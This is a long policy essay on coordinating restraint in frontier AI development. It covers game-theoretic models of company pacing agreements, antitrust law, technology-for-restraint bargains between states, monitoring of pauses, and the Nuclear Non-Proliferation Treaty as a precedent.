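| Alder secretly breaks the rule | 272 | 85 | 17% |

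If Alder slows down alone, it loses about a fifth of its payoff, and its rivals' payoffs more than double. It could avoid this loss by promising to slow down only if the others do. All three would sign such a promise, since each would get 158 instead of 48.

Keeping the promise is harder, because a company can gain by breaking it. If its rivals keep to 0.06%, Alder does best by raising its own research share to about 4%. It then finishes almost three years ahead of them and has an 86% chance of winning the prize. Its payoff rises from 158 to about 272, even though it nearly triples the risk of catastrophe. Gan therefore concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold.

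That conclusion depends on each company choosing its research share once, for the whole race. Real companies could respond to a broken promise. Fudenberg and Koh show that the threat of everyone racing in the future can give firms a reason to pace themselves now. If Alder's rivals discovered its extra research within a few months and started racing again, Alder would gain only a short lead and face a much more dangerous race. A speed agreement can therefore be self-enforcing, meaning that each company keeps it because breaking it would leave it worse off, but only if companies would notice a breach soon enough. Otherwise the agreement also needs sanctions for breaches.

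An agreement would work better if it limited something inspectors can measure, such as the compute used in a training run, rather than a share that depends on what a company calls capability research. It would also need a rule for companies that join the race later, since a newcomer outside the agreement would be in the same position as a company that had secretly broken it.

### The calls to pace AI development

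Amodei argued for pacing in a September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". Fudenberg and Koh summarise the aim as slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, joined Altman and Musk in supporting the idea, and by late September the "Pacing the Frontier" statement had more than 1,300 signatures.

Some proposals would give the government a larger role. Under a plan by the AI Futures Project, outside assessors would estimate the risk of each company's work, and the government would cap that risk. In the group's worked example, this reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a movement called Team Human that goes further, demanding an international agreement to slow AI down.

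Companies had taken some steps on their own. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on 28 September, and Altman said the next day that pacing "includes sometimes not training a model". He also said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could make confident decisions about safety. But these steps do not show that OpenAI slowed down overall. It was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time, and it announced a long list of new products on the day the accord was signed.

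Trump rejected a limit, promising on the same day that he would "never stifle" the technology. He said there was no second place in the race with China. If he is right, the prize is very large and only one side can win it. In these models, that gives rivals a reason to race harder and also a reason to want an agreement more. Critics of pacing raise a different objection, that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of companies already ahead.

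### The antitrust problem

American antitrust law makes it risky for companies to agree on a common speed without government involvement. Courts treat agreements between competitors to fix prices or restrict output as illegal without examining their effects in detail. They judge many other forms of cooperation under the rule of reason, which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. Exchanging reports about security flaws is usually easy to defend, but an agreement to delay better products is much closer to a restriction on output.

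An agreement between companies can still break antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court held that they couldn't justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was unsafe. A court might treat a limit on dangerous research differently from a ban on price competition, but companies wouldn't want to be the first to test this in court.

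The calls for pacing had already led to a lawsuit by 21 September. Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported the plaintiffs' claim that the four companies had coordinated to slow AI development, which could harm paying subscribers. Several executives can publicly support a slowdown without having agreed to one, so the plaintiffs would need more evidence than public statements. But successful plaintiffs in private antitrust cases can recover three times their losses, and even a weak case could discourage companies from discussing the pace of development.

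AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026) called it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and argued for structuring safety talks without an exemption.

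In 1969, the US government accused the big American carmakers of using an agreement to share research on pollution controls as a way to delay installing them. The carmakers settled without admitting wrongdoing. If all companies share every safety improvement, none can win customers by being safer, so each has less reason to invest in safety. An agreement between AI companies could have the same weakness, even if the companies made it with good intentions.

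Not everyone thinks that companies need an exemption. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether existing law could distinguish genuine, narrowly tailored safety cooperation from collusion, or whether regulators should provide clearer guidance. Gan notes that the Department of Justice already applies the rule of reason to standard-setting and to qualifying research ventures. Companies that notify the government of such a venture can also be made to pay only actual damages instead of triple damages. It is less clear that a cap on research would qualify. The regular meetings under the White House accord may raise antitrust concerns even though the accord's commitments don't cover speed.

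Gan's model gives some support for treating limits on research differently from agreements on prices or output. Under the common rule, companies use almost 95% of their compute to serve customers, compared with 45% when they race. Customers would therefore get more of existing AI but wait longer for better AI. The model doesn't include prices, so it can't show whether customers would gain overall, and Gan doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless.

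A narrow exemption would be easier to justify than a broad one. It could cover a limit on the most dangerous research and the inspections needed to enforce that limit, while leaving companies free to compete on price and service. An independent evaluator could collect the data, so Alder and Birch would not have to discuss their plans with each other. The limit should apply only above a high level of capability, since a small company well below the frontier adds little risk. If the exemption had an expiry date, the companies would have to show that they still needed it.

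The companies could instead ask the government to impose the limit. The law generally protects competitors who lobby together, and a company that obeys a legal limit hasn't conspired with anyone. A legal limit, unlike a private agreement, would also bind companies that refused to sign. But in autumn 2026 the administration opposed both a limit and an exemption, so companies could do little together beyond sharing safety information and auditing themselves. American law would also not bind developers in China, who would have less reason to slow down unless they received something in return.

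## Trading technology for restraint

A government that leads the AI race can't order a foreign laggard to stop, but it may be able to offer some of its technology if the laggard stops pursuing the most dangerous kind. *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft by Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager from July 2022, models such an agreement between two states. No later version seems to have appeared. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they aren't building weapons.

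### The bargain

In the model, two states build up knowledge about AI. In each period, each state chooses whether to do research. Research costs money and may produce a discovery, which adds one unit to that state's stock of knowledge. Research may also cause a failure that harms both states, such as an accident or a tool that criminals can misuse.

After some number of discoveries, a state reaches transformative AI, a breakthrough that changes the balance of power. Neither state knows the number until one of them reaches it. In every period from then on, the winner benefits and the loser is harmed, and neither can take any further action.

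At the end of each period, the leader can give the laggard any amount of its extra knowledge. The laggard can use this knowledge without risk of failure because the leader has already tested it.

Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader shares nothing after the discovery that brings transformative AI. If either breaks these terms, both go back to racing permanently.

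The leader gains because it is certain to win. The laggard gets a growing stock of tested technology without paying for research. Both suffer half as many failures as they would if both did research.

Under this agreement, the leader continues at full speed and reaches transformative AI nearly as early as the winner of a race would. Stafford and Trager expect that a laggard's withdrawal would also ease the pressure on the leader to neglect safety, but they don't model safety spending or the danger of the final system.

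### Why the gap matters

Stafford and Trager illustrate the model with these numbers:

- Research costs a country 1 per period and has a 40% chance of producing a discovery.
- Each country's research causes failures that cost both countries an average of 0.25 per period.
- A discovery earns 0.9 per period. A country that has it to itself keeps the whole amount, while two countries that both have it get half each.
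- Each discovery that goes beyond the leader's existing knowledge has a 10% chance of bringing transformative AI. This earns the winner 1 per period and costs the loser 4.
- A payoff in the next period is worth 95% as much as the same payoff now.

With this discounting, a permanent income of 1 per period, starting in the next period, is worth 19 now.

Under the deal, the laggard loses 0.25 per period from the leader's failures. Each period, the leader has a 36% chance of sharing a discovery, which is worth 0.45 × 19, or 8.55, to the laggard. The leader also has a 4% chance of reaching transformative AI, in which case the laggard loses 4 × 19, or 76. On average, the laggard loses about 0.2 per period, or 2.4 over the expected life of the deal, which it accepts if racing would be worse.

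The table gives the payoffs derived from the model's equations, excluding income from the knowledge each country already has. The leader's payoffs are calculated after it has made a discovery, when it must decide whether to share.

| Gap | Laggard's chance of winning a race | Laggard keeps the deal | Laggard races | Leader shares | Leader refuses and races |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | −2.4 | 1.7 | 26.8 | 23.7 |
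| 2 | 24% | −2.4 | −4.7 | 26.8 | 26.0 |
| 3 | 17% | −2.4 | −8.2 | 26.8 | 27.3 |

At a gap of 1, the laggard has too good a chance of winning to give up. At a gap of 2, both countries prefer the deal. At 3 or more, the leader is so likely to win that it would rather keep its discoveries. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect, because the gap must be neither too small nor too large for a deal.

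A deal is harder to reach here when less is at stake. Suppose losing the race lowers either country's payoff by 1 instead of 4. The laggard now accepts the deal at every gap. At a gap of 1, for example, it gets 23.5 from the deal and 21.0 from racing. But the leader also has less to fear from losing. It gets 26.8 from sharing, while refusing gets it 27.9 at a gap of 1 and more at wider gaps, so no gap allows a deal.

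The income from ordinary discoveries matters as well. With the cost of losing back at 4, the model's equations give the following ranges.

| Income from each discovery, per period | Result |
|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | A laggard that is far enough behind gives up without a deal |
| 0.33 to 0.50 | A distant laggard would keep racing, but the leader is willing to share with it |
| 0.50 to 1.03 | A deal is possible only at a middle gap |
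| Above 1.03 | No gap allows a deal |

A laggard with no hope of winning does research only for the income from ordinary discoveries. Research costs it 1.25 per period, including the cost of its own failures, so research is worthwhile only if a discovery earns more than 0.33. The leader would share with such a laggard only to avoid the 0.25 per period in damage that the laggard's failures cause. By withholding a discovery, the leader keeps half of that discovery's income, so it shares only if the income is at most 0.50.

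Ordinary AI is already very valuable, which makes a deal less likely unless failures are very harmful or the final prize is very large. The United States and China are hard to place in these tables. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, but nobody knows how many discoveries that lead represents.

### Paying with cash

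The leader could instead pay the laggard to stay out of the race. A single large payment doesn't work, because the laggard can take the money and start racing again. Regular payments avoid this problem, but they can fail because the leader shares no technology. The gap grows with each discovery until the laggard has no realistic chance of winning, at which point the leader can stop paying.

Suppose a laggard would drop out of a race once it was five discoveries behind. The leader will stop giving it technology at that point, so a laggard that is four behind expects the transfers to end after the leader's next discovery. If the leader makes a discovery in half of all periods, the laggard can expect only about two more transfers and may prefer to race while it still can. A leader that expects this stops the transfers when the gap is four, which gives the laggard a reason to race at three, and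 so on until there is no deal. If the leader makes a discovery in only 1% of periods, the laggard can expect about 100 more transfers and has a good reason to wait.

Sharing technology prevents this unravelling because it keeps the gap constant. The laggard can always go back to racing, so the leader always has a reason to keep its promise. Stafford and Trager found that sharing technology can work even if cash payments would not, when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is a long way off.

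They also found cases where only cash works. The example in which losing costs 1 is one of them. If the leader paid 3 per period until it reached transformative AI, both countries would be better off than if they raced, at any gap. The leader has less reason to break this deal than one to share technology, because skipping a payment saves it only 3, while withholding a discovery is worth an extra 8.55.

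A third option is to let the laggard use the leader's AI without learning how it works. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) distinguishes between giving foreign users access to a model over the internet and transferring the model to a licensed organisation in their country. Online access is more like cash, because the leader can cut it off at any time and the gap can keep growing. A transferred model is more like shared technology, because the leader can't easily take it back.

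Even access to a model over the internet can reveal more than the leader intends. In distillation, developers train one model on the outputs of another. Fudan University describes a White House memorandum that accused foreign actors, mainly in China, of running "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. If the laggard can copy a system this way, the leader loses some of its lead by granting access.

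### Cheating in secret

The analysis so far assumes that each country can see whether the other is keeping the deal. Stafford and Trager drop this assumption for one country at a time.

In the first version, the laggard can do research in secret while still receiving the leader's technology. It can't make much use of its own discoveries without revealing them, and a failure would expose it. In some cases the laggard still gains by cheating, and the leader won't share if it expects this. In others the laggard keeps its promise even though nobody can check, because secret research costs money and the leader is already giving it technology for free. It is more likely to keep its promise if transformative AI is far off or if failures are frequent or damaging.

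In the second version, the laggard can't see when the leader makes a discovery, so the leader shares one on a fixed schedule. With the numbers above, the leader makes a discovery every 2.5 periods on average, so the gap tends to shrink if it shares one every second period and grow if it shares one every third. After a run of bad luck, the leader may have nothing left to share. The laggard can't tell this from cheating, so the deal collapses. Such deals can still be worthwhile if discoveries come at a moderate rate, earn a moderate income and are each unlikely to bring transformative AI.

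These results show that a deal doesn't always need perfect monitoring, but real rivals would face both problems at once. Stafford and Trager argue that large-scale cheating would probably be visible, since it requires hiring people and acquiring resources. They also suggest that being able to cheat a little could make a hesitant laggard more willing to join.

### Sharing without closing the gap

In the model, each discovery builds on the one before, and enough of them lead to transformative AI. The ordinary technology that the leader shares is therefore also what the laggard would need to win a race. Sharing it is safe only because the leader controls the exact size of the gap. In the example with a gap of 2, a leader that shared one discovery too many would reduce the gap to 1, and the laggard would then rather race.

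Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) warn in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* that sharing could draw a country into a race it would otherwise have avoided. Sharing could also make a country more reckless if, like the moderately hostile laggard in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, it holds back only while it is behind.

A constant gap may become easier to close over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader and a follower whose computing power doubles every six months. If both pause, the gap stays the same, but the later the follower secretly restarted, the faster it could close the gap. It would need 12 months at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two years. In Stafford and Trager's model, the chance of a discovery never changes, so a gap of 2 is always equally hard to close.

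In Gan's model, the follower gets about 81% of its initial progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader without any agreement. That share comes from the model's assumptions rather than measurement. If it is roughly right, the leader has less to offer in exchange for restraint, because the follower will get much of the technology anyway. The leader would have to protect its discoveries better before it could trade them.

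The leader could try to share only technology of little use in a race. Stafford and Trager compare ordinary AI to nuclear energy and transformative AI to nuclear weapons, but the two kinds of AI are harder to separate, since the same general model can help doctors, programmers and weapons designers. Dennis and colleagues suggest sharing tools for narrower purposes, such as defending against cyberattacks or detecting outbreaks of disease. They note that the United States already shares data with China to prevent satellites from colliding.

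Safety research is another candidate, although some of it also improves performance. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) imagines a technique that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, and suggests that the United States would probably want even its adversaries to use it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that every country has an incentive to spread ways to keep AI under control.

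That incentive makes safety research easy to share but a poor thing to offer in exchange for restraint. If the leader benefits whenever the laggard's systems become safer, it will want to share the research whether or not the laggard stops racing, so a threat to withhold it is hard to believe. To get restraint in return, the leader has to offer something it would otherwise prefer to keep.

### Promises about life after the race

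A laggard that accepts the deal lets its rival win, so it has to consider how the winner will treat it. In the model, the cost of losing includes everything the laggard fears from its rival's victory. Dennis and colleagues suggest that the leader could reduce this cost through benefit sharing, which means giving other countries resources, access to AI systems or money so that they also gain from AI. For example, the leader could promise to share part of its profits and some useful technologies.

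Such a promise can make a deal possible when offering technology alone would fail. Suppose it halves the laggard's cost of losing from 4 to 2, while the leader's stays at 4. At a gap of 1, the laggard gets 14.9 from the deal and 14.6 from racing, so it accepts. The leader has as much to fear from a race as before, so it is also willing to share. By contrast, when the cost of losing fell for both countries, the leader no longer had a reason to cooperate.

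This promise is hard to enforce because the leader would have to keep it after winning, when the laggard could no longer threaten to race. Dennis and colleagues cite the record of foreign aid as a reason for doubt. The United Nations has long asked rich countries to give 0.7% of their national income, but in 2023 only five of 31 countries exceeded that target. A country that had planned around shared benefits could also become more vulnerable if the leader withdrew them.

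*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that is close to a decisive strategic advantage, meaning an overwhelming lead in power, and tries to signal that it won't use this advantage to violate its rival's sovereignty. If the rival isn't convinced, it may attack first. Stafford and Trager leave conflict and sabotage to future research, so the laggard in their model can only race or accept the deal.

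The effect of restraint also depends on whether the danger ends when one country wins. In Gan's model, a 24-month pause by both countries reduces the chance of catastrophe from about 80% to 7% if the first country to finish can make the other's development safe. If the follower's development remains dangerous until it finishes too, the chance after the same pause is 79%. A deal that lasts only until the leader wins could therefore leave most of the risk in place.

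### Companies and other countries

A government that makes such a deal has to deliver technology that private companies own. Dennis and colleagues note that information about how to train a model is often central to a company's business, so companies would probably resist handing it to a foreign rival. Stafford and Trager point out that governments have some control over technology, for instance through export rules or nationalisation. An American government could easily allow exports that companies wanted to make, but forcing them to teach their methods to competitors would be much harder.

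The model also has only two countries. Most countries are so far behind that they wouldn't join the race, so the leader doesn't need to pay them to stay out. It may still want them to adopt safety standards or help enforce export controls. Dennis and colleagues describe benefit sharing as one way to encourage this, though a powerful country could also use it to force poorer ones into policies they don't want.

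Exclusion can serve the same purpose as a reward. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) discusses a proposal for an international organisation that would certify countries' compliance with safety standards. Certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. If the leading AI countries joined, others would have a strong reason to follow. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further. Its members would agree not to build superintelligence, and only they could own chips that might lead to it if left unsupervised.

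The leader gives up less by excluding countries than by giving technology away, and exclusion doesn't help a laggard catch up. But it works only on countries that can't make what they need or buy it elsewhere. In case a country outside an agreement acquires enough chips to rival its members, Finke recommends letting members withdraw with four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. In a technology-for-restraint agreement, a country that withdrew would keep everything it had already learned.

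### Pausing together

Under more recent proposals, the leader would stop as well. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a deal between the United States and China to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Gan, the two countries would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI matched top human experts, and start again in 2040. Inspectors would count chips and check data centres, companies could train models only in audited facilities, and research would be transparent. This transparency would share some of the leader's knowledge, although the deal isn't a sale of technology.

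*Agreements Have a Clock* examines how long a pause like this could last. In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that races in secret gets 3.2 if the other doesn't respond in time, but only 1 if it does. Compared with pausing, cheating gains 0.7 if it works and loses 1.5 if it doesn't, so it stops being attractive once the chance of timely discovery reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32%.

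Reaching 32% becomes more expensive as the pause continues, because a country that cheats needs less time to catch up. Each country gains 1.5 from the pause, so it will pay at most that much for monitoring. At the monitoring costs Gan assumes, both countries can afford enough monitoring only if they have at least 6.9 months to respond. The follower's catch-up time falls below 6.9 months once the pause has lasted 18.9 months, and voluntary cooperation can then break down. Halving the cost of monitoring would delay that point to 31.8 months. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement would be impossible from the start.

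If the follower commits to doing as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors can verify this, the limit rises from 18.9 to 25.5 months, because the research makes the pause more valuable and secret development less attractive. All these periods are still much shorter than the five-year pause in *AI 2040*, which would need much better monitoring or a faster response.

The figures depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration and assume that a country gains a lot by getting ahead temporarily. In Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, a follower that cheats from the beginning overtakes the leader, but the leader still reaches the final milestone first after it restarts. If only the final milestone matters, the follower has little reason to cheat.

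*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses a simpler model to study controls built into AI chips. Suppose winning a race safely is worth twice as much as keeping an agreement, and losing is worth nothing. If each side notices violations quickly, the first to cheat has only about a 50% chance of winning, and even a small risk of catastrophe makes cheating a bad choice. If slow detection raises that chance to 90%, the agreement holds only if a race would carry at least a 44% risk of catastrophe. Chips that revealed violations quickly could therefore help sustain an agreement, as shared technology does in Stafford and Trager's deal.

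Countries might not accept so much monitoring. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* raises this doubt about a moratorium and suggests that steering AI development may be more feasible than restricting it. Inspectors who can see enough to verify a pause may also learn military or commercial secrets, and Gan's monitoring costs do not include this risk.

In 2026, American policy was closer to denying China technology than to trading it for restraint. Fudan University's commentary describes continuing pressure in Washington for tighter controls on chip exports to China. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* described the two governments as further apart on AI policy than at any time in the past decade, although their researchers still worked together. In a small exception, the two governments agreed in September on a channel for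 AI incidents. The United States could make export controls part of a bargain by offering to relax them in return for verified restraint. Without such an offer, the controls may slow China down without giving it a reason to stop.

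## What the Non-Proliferation Treaty shows

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the best-known example of trading technology for restraint. Countries began signing it in July 1968, and it now has 191 members, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). Only nine countries have nuclear weapons. *The IAEA Solution* partly credits the offer of civilian nuclear technology for this, and uses the treaty as its case study for a similar deal on AI. But scholars disagree about whether the treaty was such a trade, and AI differs from nuclear weapons in ways that would make a deal harder.

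### The bargain in the text

The treaty gives its members unequal rights. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China count as nuclear-weapon states because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. All other members must do without. These are the main terms in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* (UNODA is the United Nations' disarmament office):

- **Article I:** nuclear-weapon states may not give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other countries to make them.
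- **Article II:** the other members may not make or acquire them.
- **Article III:** those members must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check all their nuclear material.
- **Article IV:** every member has a right to peaceful nuclear energy, and all undertake to "facilitate" the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for it.
- **Article VI:** all members must negotiate in good faith to end the nuclear arms race and to disarm.

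Inspectors can check whether a country is keeping its promise not to build weapons, but the promises it receives in return are vaguer. Article IV doesn't set an amount of technology that suppliers must share, and Article VI sets no date for disarmament. A member can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* lists the lack of enforcement provisions as one of the treaty's weaknesses.

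### How peaceful technology got into the treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union started with a simple ban, agreeing by the end of 1966 that nobody should transfer nuclear weapons technology to countries that lacked it. Many of those countries objected to a permanent division between nuclear and non-nuclear states. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments* (Burr, 2018) contains American records of what followed. In April 1967 the State Department official Henry Owen described these countries' fear of "being frozen indefinitely into second class status". He suggested, among other things, assuring them that peaceful nuclear technology would be available.

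The joint draft of August 1967 included an article on peaceful uses of nuclear energy. American negotiators had wanted to save it as a later concession, but the Soviets persuaded them to put it in from the start. The draft left Article III blank because the two sides still disagreed about inspections. West Germany and its neighbours wanted to rely on Euratom, their own nuclear organisation, which the Soviet Union didn't trust to police them. Japan worried that the treaty would hinder its nuclear research. The final version of Article III lets countries negotiate with the IAEA as a group and requires inspections to avoid hampering their economic or technological development.

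In September 1967, Mexico's ambassador, Jorge Castañeda, tried to strengthen Article IV. His proposal, recorded in a US State Department telegram, would have given members a "duty" to help according to their ability. Both superpowers rejected any obligation but accepted the milder word "facilitate", which Nigeria had suggested. Other proposals for specific sharing requirements also failed, according to New Paradigms Forum's *Evaluating the NPT*. Countries without nuclear weapons therefore got a promise of cooperation, but no claim to any particular technology.

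### The agency's two jobs

Governments founded the IAEA in 1957, eleven years before the treaty gave it a much larger inspection job. Each treaty member without nuclear weapons declares its nuclear material and facilities to the agency. Inspectors check the records, measure the material, and use seals and cameras to find out whether anyone has moved it between visits. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, as roughly enough for one bomb, and inspectors try to notice quickly if that much goes missing.

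Inspections work better for declared material than for secret programmes. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency discovered that Iraq, a treaty member, had been working on nuclear weapons, partly at a site they had regularly visited. The agency then drew up a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access in countries that accept it. The agency can report a violation to the UN Security Council, but it can't punish anyone itself.

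The IAEA also helps countries use nuclear technology in medicine, farming and power generation, and advises them on preventing accidents and theft. Countries don't have to join the treaty to get this help, so it gives them only a weak incentive to forgo nuclear weapons. Pakistan, for example, has nuclear weapons and has never signed the treaty, but it receives assistance as a member of the agency.

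### Whether the trade worked

The case for the treaty usually starts with the number of nuclear-armed countries. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. *The IAEA Solution* cites an estimate that about 40 countries could build them.

| Countries with nuclear weapons | Position under the treaty |
|---|---|
| United States, Russia, Britain, France, China | Recognised as nuclear-weapon states |
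| India, Israel, Pakistan | Never joined |
| North Korea | Joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006 |

Only one country that promised under the treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons has later tested one. That is a good record, but access to civilian nuclear technology may not be the reason for it.

The political scientist Dane Swango denies that the treaty was a technology bargain. He argues that the promise in Article IV was not much of a concession, because the United States was already helping other countries with nuclear energy when this suited its broader interests, and it continued to do so. It was also willing to share technology with some countries that stayed outside the treaty (Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2015, *H-Diplo/ISSF Forum, No. 8*). *The IAEA Solution* replies that the promise was essential for winning over the countries that would have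 to give up nuclear weapons.

Both sides could be right about 1968, since the promise may have won support for the treaty even though the United States gave up little by making it. But a technology-for-restraint agreement also requires the leader to withhold technology from a laggard that refuses the deal, and the United States wasn't consistently doing so then.

India's nuclear test in 1974 made suppliers stricter. Canada had agreed in 1955 to supply India with a research reactor, and the United States had provided 21 tons of heavy water to run it. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Nuclear India and the Non-Proliferation Treaty*, the reactor's design was ideal for producing weapons-grade plutonium, and India used plutonium from the reactor in the test. Most major suppliers then began to help only countries that joined nonproliferation agreements, so joining mattered more for getting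 help than it had when countries first signed the treaty. Rebecca Davis Gibbons, in *Supply to Deny* (2020), uses case studies of governments' decisions to argue that this restriction persuaded some of them to join the treaty.

### Whether civilian help spread the bomb

Assistance could persuade countries to join the treaty and still make it easier for them to build weapons. Several studies have looked for this effect:

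- Matthew Kroenig (2009) examined sensitive assistance, such as help with bomb designs, weapons-grade material or the plants that produce it. Countries that received it were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons.
- Matthew Fuhrmann, who also wrote about civilian cooperation in *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, collected more than 2,000 civilian cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. In a 2009 article, Fuhrmann found that even ordinary civilian help made countries more likely to start a weapons programme, especially if they faced security threats.
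- Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow (2014) studied the IAEA's own assistance projects since 1972. Countries that received help with the nuclear fuel cycle, the steps for producing and reprocessing fuel, were more likely to seek nuclear weapons.

These are correlations, and a government that already wants a bomb has a good reason to ask for civilian help. Few countries have seriously pursued nuclear weapons, so a handful of cases can strongly affect the results. But India's reactor is a clear example of civilian help contributing to a bomb.

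The treaty seems to have the opposite effect. Fuhrmann's 2009 article also found that members were less likely to start a weapons programme, but this could be because the countries that joined had no interest in the bomb. Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu (2016) tried to correct for this by estimating how willing each country was to accept such commitments, and still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

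The trade as a whole helps only if membership prevents more weapons programmes than assistance causes. Suppose that, with neither treaty nor assistance, 10 out of 100 countries would start a programme, and that assistance raises this number by half, to 15. The trade helps if membership then halves the number, to 7.5 on average, but backfires if membership reduces it by only a quarter, to about 11. The studies don't show which case is closer to the truth, because they cover different kinds of assistance and different periods.

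Leaders can improve the odds by choosing what to share. The United States publicly accepted that plutonium reprocessing could be a peaceful activity under inspection, but worked with its allies to restrict exports of the most sensitive equipment, such as centrifuges for enriching uranium. An AI leader could do much the same by offering only online access to its models.

### Alliances, sanctions and cost

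Many countries had other reasons not to build nuclear weapons. The United States promised to defend allies such as West Germany and Japan with its own. It also used threats to press South Korea to abandon a weapons programme in the 1970s, and South Korea joined the treaty in 1975.

Nicholas Miller, one of the reviewers in the forum with Gavin, argued in 2014 that sanctions prevented more weapons programmes than people realise. From the late 1970s, American law made the threat of sanctions credible. Countries that depended on the United States didn't start programmes, so the United States rarely had to punish them. The countries that did start programmes were mostly isolated and had little to lose, which made sanctions look ineffective.

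Most governments also had little reason to build nuclear weapons, since a programme takes years and a lot of money and they had no enemy that would justify it. They gave up little by joining the treaty, so a small inducement may have been enough to attract them.

Ukraine shows how these reasons can combine. It inherited Soviet nuclear weapons in 1991 and gave them up in return for fuel for its power stations, along with security assurances from the United States, Britain and Russia. Russia began seizing Ukrainian territory in 2014. The fuel was easy to deliver while Ukraine still held the warheads, but Ukraine needed the assurances most after it had given them up.

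An AI deal that offered only technology would therefore rely more heavily on technology as an incentive than the nuclear treaty did. The United States could also offer its allies protection. It has no comparable protection to offer China, and threats of sanctions work less well against a country that depends less on the United States.

### The treaty in 2026

Members review the treaty every five years, and in May 2026 they failed to agree on a final document for the third time in a row. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that an important reason was a sentence saying Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on criticising Iran, but Iran refused and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even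 further away* (Chatham House, 2026) adds that Russia, China and Iran blocked even an agreement on improving the review process.

The nuclear-weapon states cooperated only in removing specific disarmament commitments from the draft. *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026) concludes that countries still strongly support the treaty in words but do too little to carry it out. The treaty continues despite the failed conference, and its members will hold the next one in 2031.

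Iran is a more immediate danger to the treaty. It has long said its nuclear programme is peaceful, and it interprets Article IV as including a right to enrich uranium. The United States and Israel bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025 and attacked the country again in February 2026. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since. The UN agency puts Iran's stockpile at 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, but it can't verify this. That stockpile would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for around ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

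On 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" inspectors (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Iran says it will resume full cooperation when conditions permit, but it can't discuss inspections while the American president is threatening its nuclear facilities. Its members of parliament have debated leaving the treaty, according to *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (Euronews, 2026).

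Inspectors could measure Iran's stockpile fairly exactly until the attacks, but that didn't settle how to respond to it. A country considering an AI deal could also conclude that facilities it opens to inspectors may become targets. It would probably want promises that nobody would attack its declared data centres and that inspectors would keep what they learned confidential.

### How AI differs from nuclear weapons

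By 1968 the first nuclear race was over. Five countries had tested bombs, and everyone knew what the weapons could do. Under an AI deal, a laggard would let its rival be the first to build something whose power nobody has measured. This difference affects the laggard's ability to change its mind, although *The IAEA Solution* treats it as a simplification that leaves the basic strategy unchanged. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can retaliate after an attack. A country that leaves the nuclear treaty can therefore still protect itself with a few bombs, as North Korea did. They see no similar point at which more AI capability adds little, so a laggard that left an AI agreement after its rival had won might gain nothing.

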